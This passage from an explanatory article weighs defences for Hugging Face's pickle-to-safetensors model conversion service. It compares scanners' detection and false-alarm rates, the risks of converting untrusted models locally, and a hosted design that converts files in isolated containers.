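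PickleScan also raises false alarms. It flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about 25 percent. This figure probably overstates the rate for ordinary models, because the sample consisted of 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labeled unsafe and others for which it had no valid scan result. Still, a conversion service that rejected every flagged file would turn away some users with harmless models.

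*DITTO*'s own scanner, which uses a language model to judge what suspicious instructions are for, did much better. It found all 92 malicious models in the researchers' collection and wrongly flagged only 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. But the collection includes attacks that the researchers already knew about, and future attackers can test their files against the scanner before uploading them.

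Scanning is therefore worth adding to the example service, as long as the service's security doesn't depend on it. If the scanner misses a malicious file, the file should still open in a container with nothing to steal.

### Converting on your own computer

Local conversion removes the shared service, so nobody has to trust a bot. It works well for owners who made the original file, because they have little reason to fear its contents. They can upload the safetensors version directly.

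Converting a stranger's model locally moves the danger to the user's computer, which may hold personal files, passwords and a Hugging Face token. Hugging Face's script uses the user's token to open the pull request, so the combination that made the 2024 attack possible would exist again there. The user can convert the file in an offline container and upload the result from outside it, but this takes more skill than typing a model's name into a web form.

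Having users convert models themselves also exposes more computers to untrusted files. If 1,000 people each convert the same untrusted model, 1,000 computers open the pickle file. A hosted service can open it in two isolated containers and give everyone the checked result.

The hosted design takes more work to build and run than the single program Hugging Face runs now, because the company would have to maintain separate programs, protect the signing keys and investigate mismatches. Users would also wait longer while new containers start and the second conversion finishes. The extra computing should be modest. Even at the bot's early rate of almost 3,900 contributions a month, the service would have started only about five pairs of containers an hour.
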